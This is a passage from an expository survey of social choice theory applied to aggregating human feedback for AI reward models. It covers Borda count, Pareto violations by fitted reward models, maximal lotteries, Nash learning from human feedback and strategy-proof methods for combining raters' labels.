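| Values for replies 1, 2, 3: three raters | Two raters | Total for reply 1 | Total for reply 2 |
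|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 30 | 47 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 46 | 23 |

The Borda count picks reply 2 in both cases, but in the second case reply 1 is worth twice as much to the panel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that uses only pairwise choices can always recover the order of average values.

Borda's extra information also depends on which other replies are in the sample. In the example, reply 2 beats reply 1 only because of reply 3, which nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to handle near-duplicates by giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others. The developer has to decide how to measure resemblance, and the method doesn't help with a reply that is different but irrelevant.

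When rankings produce a majority cycle, no rule can follow every majority, so it is reasonable to decide by the size of the majorities. This conflict does not arise on a single-peaked panel, so a developer who chooses Borda for the sake of compromise gives up IIA unnecessarily.

### Imposing Arrow's conditions on the scores

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* covers single-peaked preferences in the same unit as RLHF. The recent methods described below make other assumptions about preferences or none.

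The Borda count satisfies weak Pareto, but a reward model that has to compute scores from features of the replies can violate it, which is a worse failure than violating IIA. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) find that when scores are weighted sums of features, the fitted scores can contradict a unanimous panel. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that this can also happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of limited size.

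An example with a single rater explains the failure. Suppose replies x, y and z have two features, with the values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values a reply at half its first feature plus its second, which gives 0.5, 0 and 0.05 and the ranking x-z-y. If the squares of the reward model's weights must add up to one, the best-fitting weights are about 0.998 and 0.06. Reply z then scores about −0.09, below y's 0, even though the rater prefers z. The comparisons with x affect the fit most because they involve large differences in features, while y and z are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss. With several raters, disagreement has the same effect as a limit on the weights, because large gaps between scores increase the loss when labels contradict each other.

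Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and involve differences of equal size. Even then, the scores may contradict a transitive majority ranking. In Hollender and Kraiczy's model, each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. This restriction on preferences is not single-peakedness. With two features and positive weights on both, majority rule adopts the ranking of the rater with the median weight.

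Nasipuri and colleagues make no assumption about raters' preferences. They adjust the replies' scores by the smallest total amount that makes the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. If majorities form a cycle, they drop enough majority comparisons to break it, but never a unanimous one. By Arrow's theorem, such a method must violate IIA unless it has a dictator. Here, whether it keeps a majority comparison can depend on the others in the cycle.

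The adjustments exist only for replies that raters have judged, so a chatbot can't use them for new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also fit a plain weighted sum that trades off violations against the size of the adjustments. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, this method produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting.

### Lotteries over replies

Maura-Rivero and colleagues replace the scores with a *maximal lottery*. This lottery gives each reply a probability, chosen so that a reply drawn from it wins on average at least as many votes as it loses against a reply drawn from any other lottery. They show that an existing family of training methods, *Nash learning from human feedback*, approximates such lotteries. These methods train a chatbot so that raters prefer its replies to those of any alternative at least half the time.

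The approach needs no restriction on preferences. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always selects it, so when an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences, the lottery selects the median rater's favourite. For the five raters in the example, it selects reply 1.

If three raters form a Condorcet cycle, the maximal lottery gives each reply a probability of one third. When the majorities differ in size, the probabilities can be very unequal. In the earlier panel of 101 raters, 50 ranked the replies 1-2-3, 50 ranked them 2-3-1 and one ranked them 3-1-2. The lottery gives reply 1 a probability of 98% and each of the others 1%. If the one rater who chose 3-1-2 switches to 2-3-1, the lottery always selects reply 2.

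Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee for average value among rules that use anonymous pairwise choices. On the reply scale, however, a lottery lets someone who wants dangerous details get them by asking repeatedly. If a chatbot gives a full answer a third of the time and otherwise holds something back, it has an 87% chance of giving the full answer at least once in five attempts.

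Pásztor and colleagues avoid randomness by training two parts in sequence. The first commits to a reply, and the second is given that reply and searches for one that raters prefer to it. The first part learns to choose the reply that is hardest to beat. This also works for any pattern of pairwise preferences, but when there is a cycle, raters may prefer another reply to whichever one the first part chooses.

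### Strategic labels

A rater who knows how the developer combines the labels can try to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, restated here in terms of helpfulness and caution. One reply scores ½ on both qualities, and another scores ¾ on helpfulness and 0 on caution. Rater A values only helpfulness, and rater B values only caution. If both are honest, the balanced reply has the higher total value, 1 against ¾. But if A pretends to dislike caution as much as B likes it, their preferences about caution cancel out, and the more helpful reply wins by ¾ to ½.

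With k raters, any strategy-proof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, under which a strategy-proof rule for unrestricted preferences either follows one rater or chooses between only two options. The theorem does not apply to Moulin's medians, which need to be strategy-proof only for single-peaked preferences.

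Kleine Buening and colleagues also use medians, but they restrict preferences differently, by assuming that each rater values replies by a weighted sum of known features. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature and allows for errors in the estimates. It is approximately strategy-proof, and the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater provides more labels that cover the possible replies well.

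The guarantee also requires that the chatbot can reach any combination of average feature levels within fixed limits. The median weight then determines each feature separately, and lying about one feature can't get someone more of another. If helpfulness and caution are two of the features, this assumption rules out a trade-off between them, because it requires that a chatbot can be as helpful as possible and as cautious as possible at once.

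Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume weighted sums but don't need this condition. They study how to combine raters' weights, setting aside how to estimate them. One method uses the weights to infer how each rater would vote whenever the chatbot must choose between two replies, then settles each choice by a separate vote. Another picks a rater at random and follows that rater's preferences on every choice. Both methods are strategy-proof and follow the panel's preferences when all its members share them.

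One advantage of voting with weights over voting on each request directly is that raters can vote on requests they have never seen. With only two replies to choose from, the votes can't form a cycle. If the chatbot used these votes to rank three or more replies to the same request, cycles could form unless the raters' rankings were single-peaked or met some other condition that rules cycles out.
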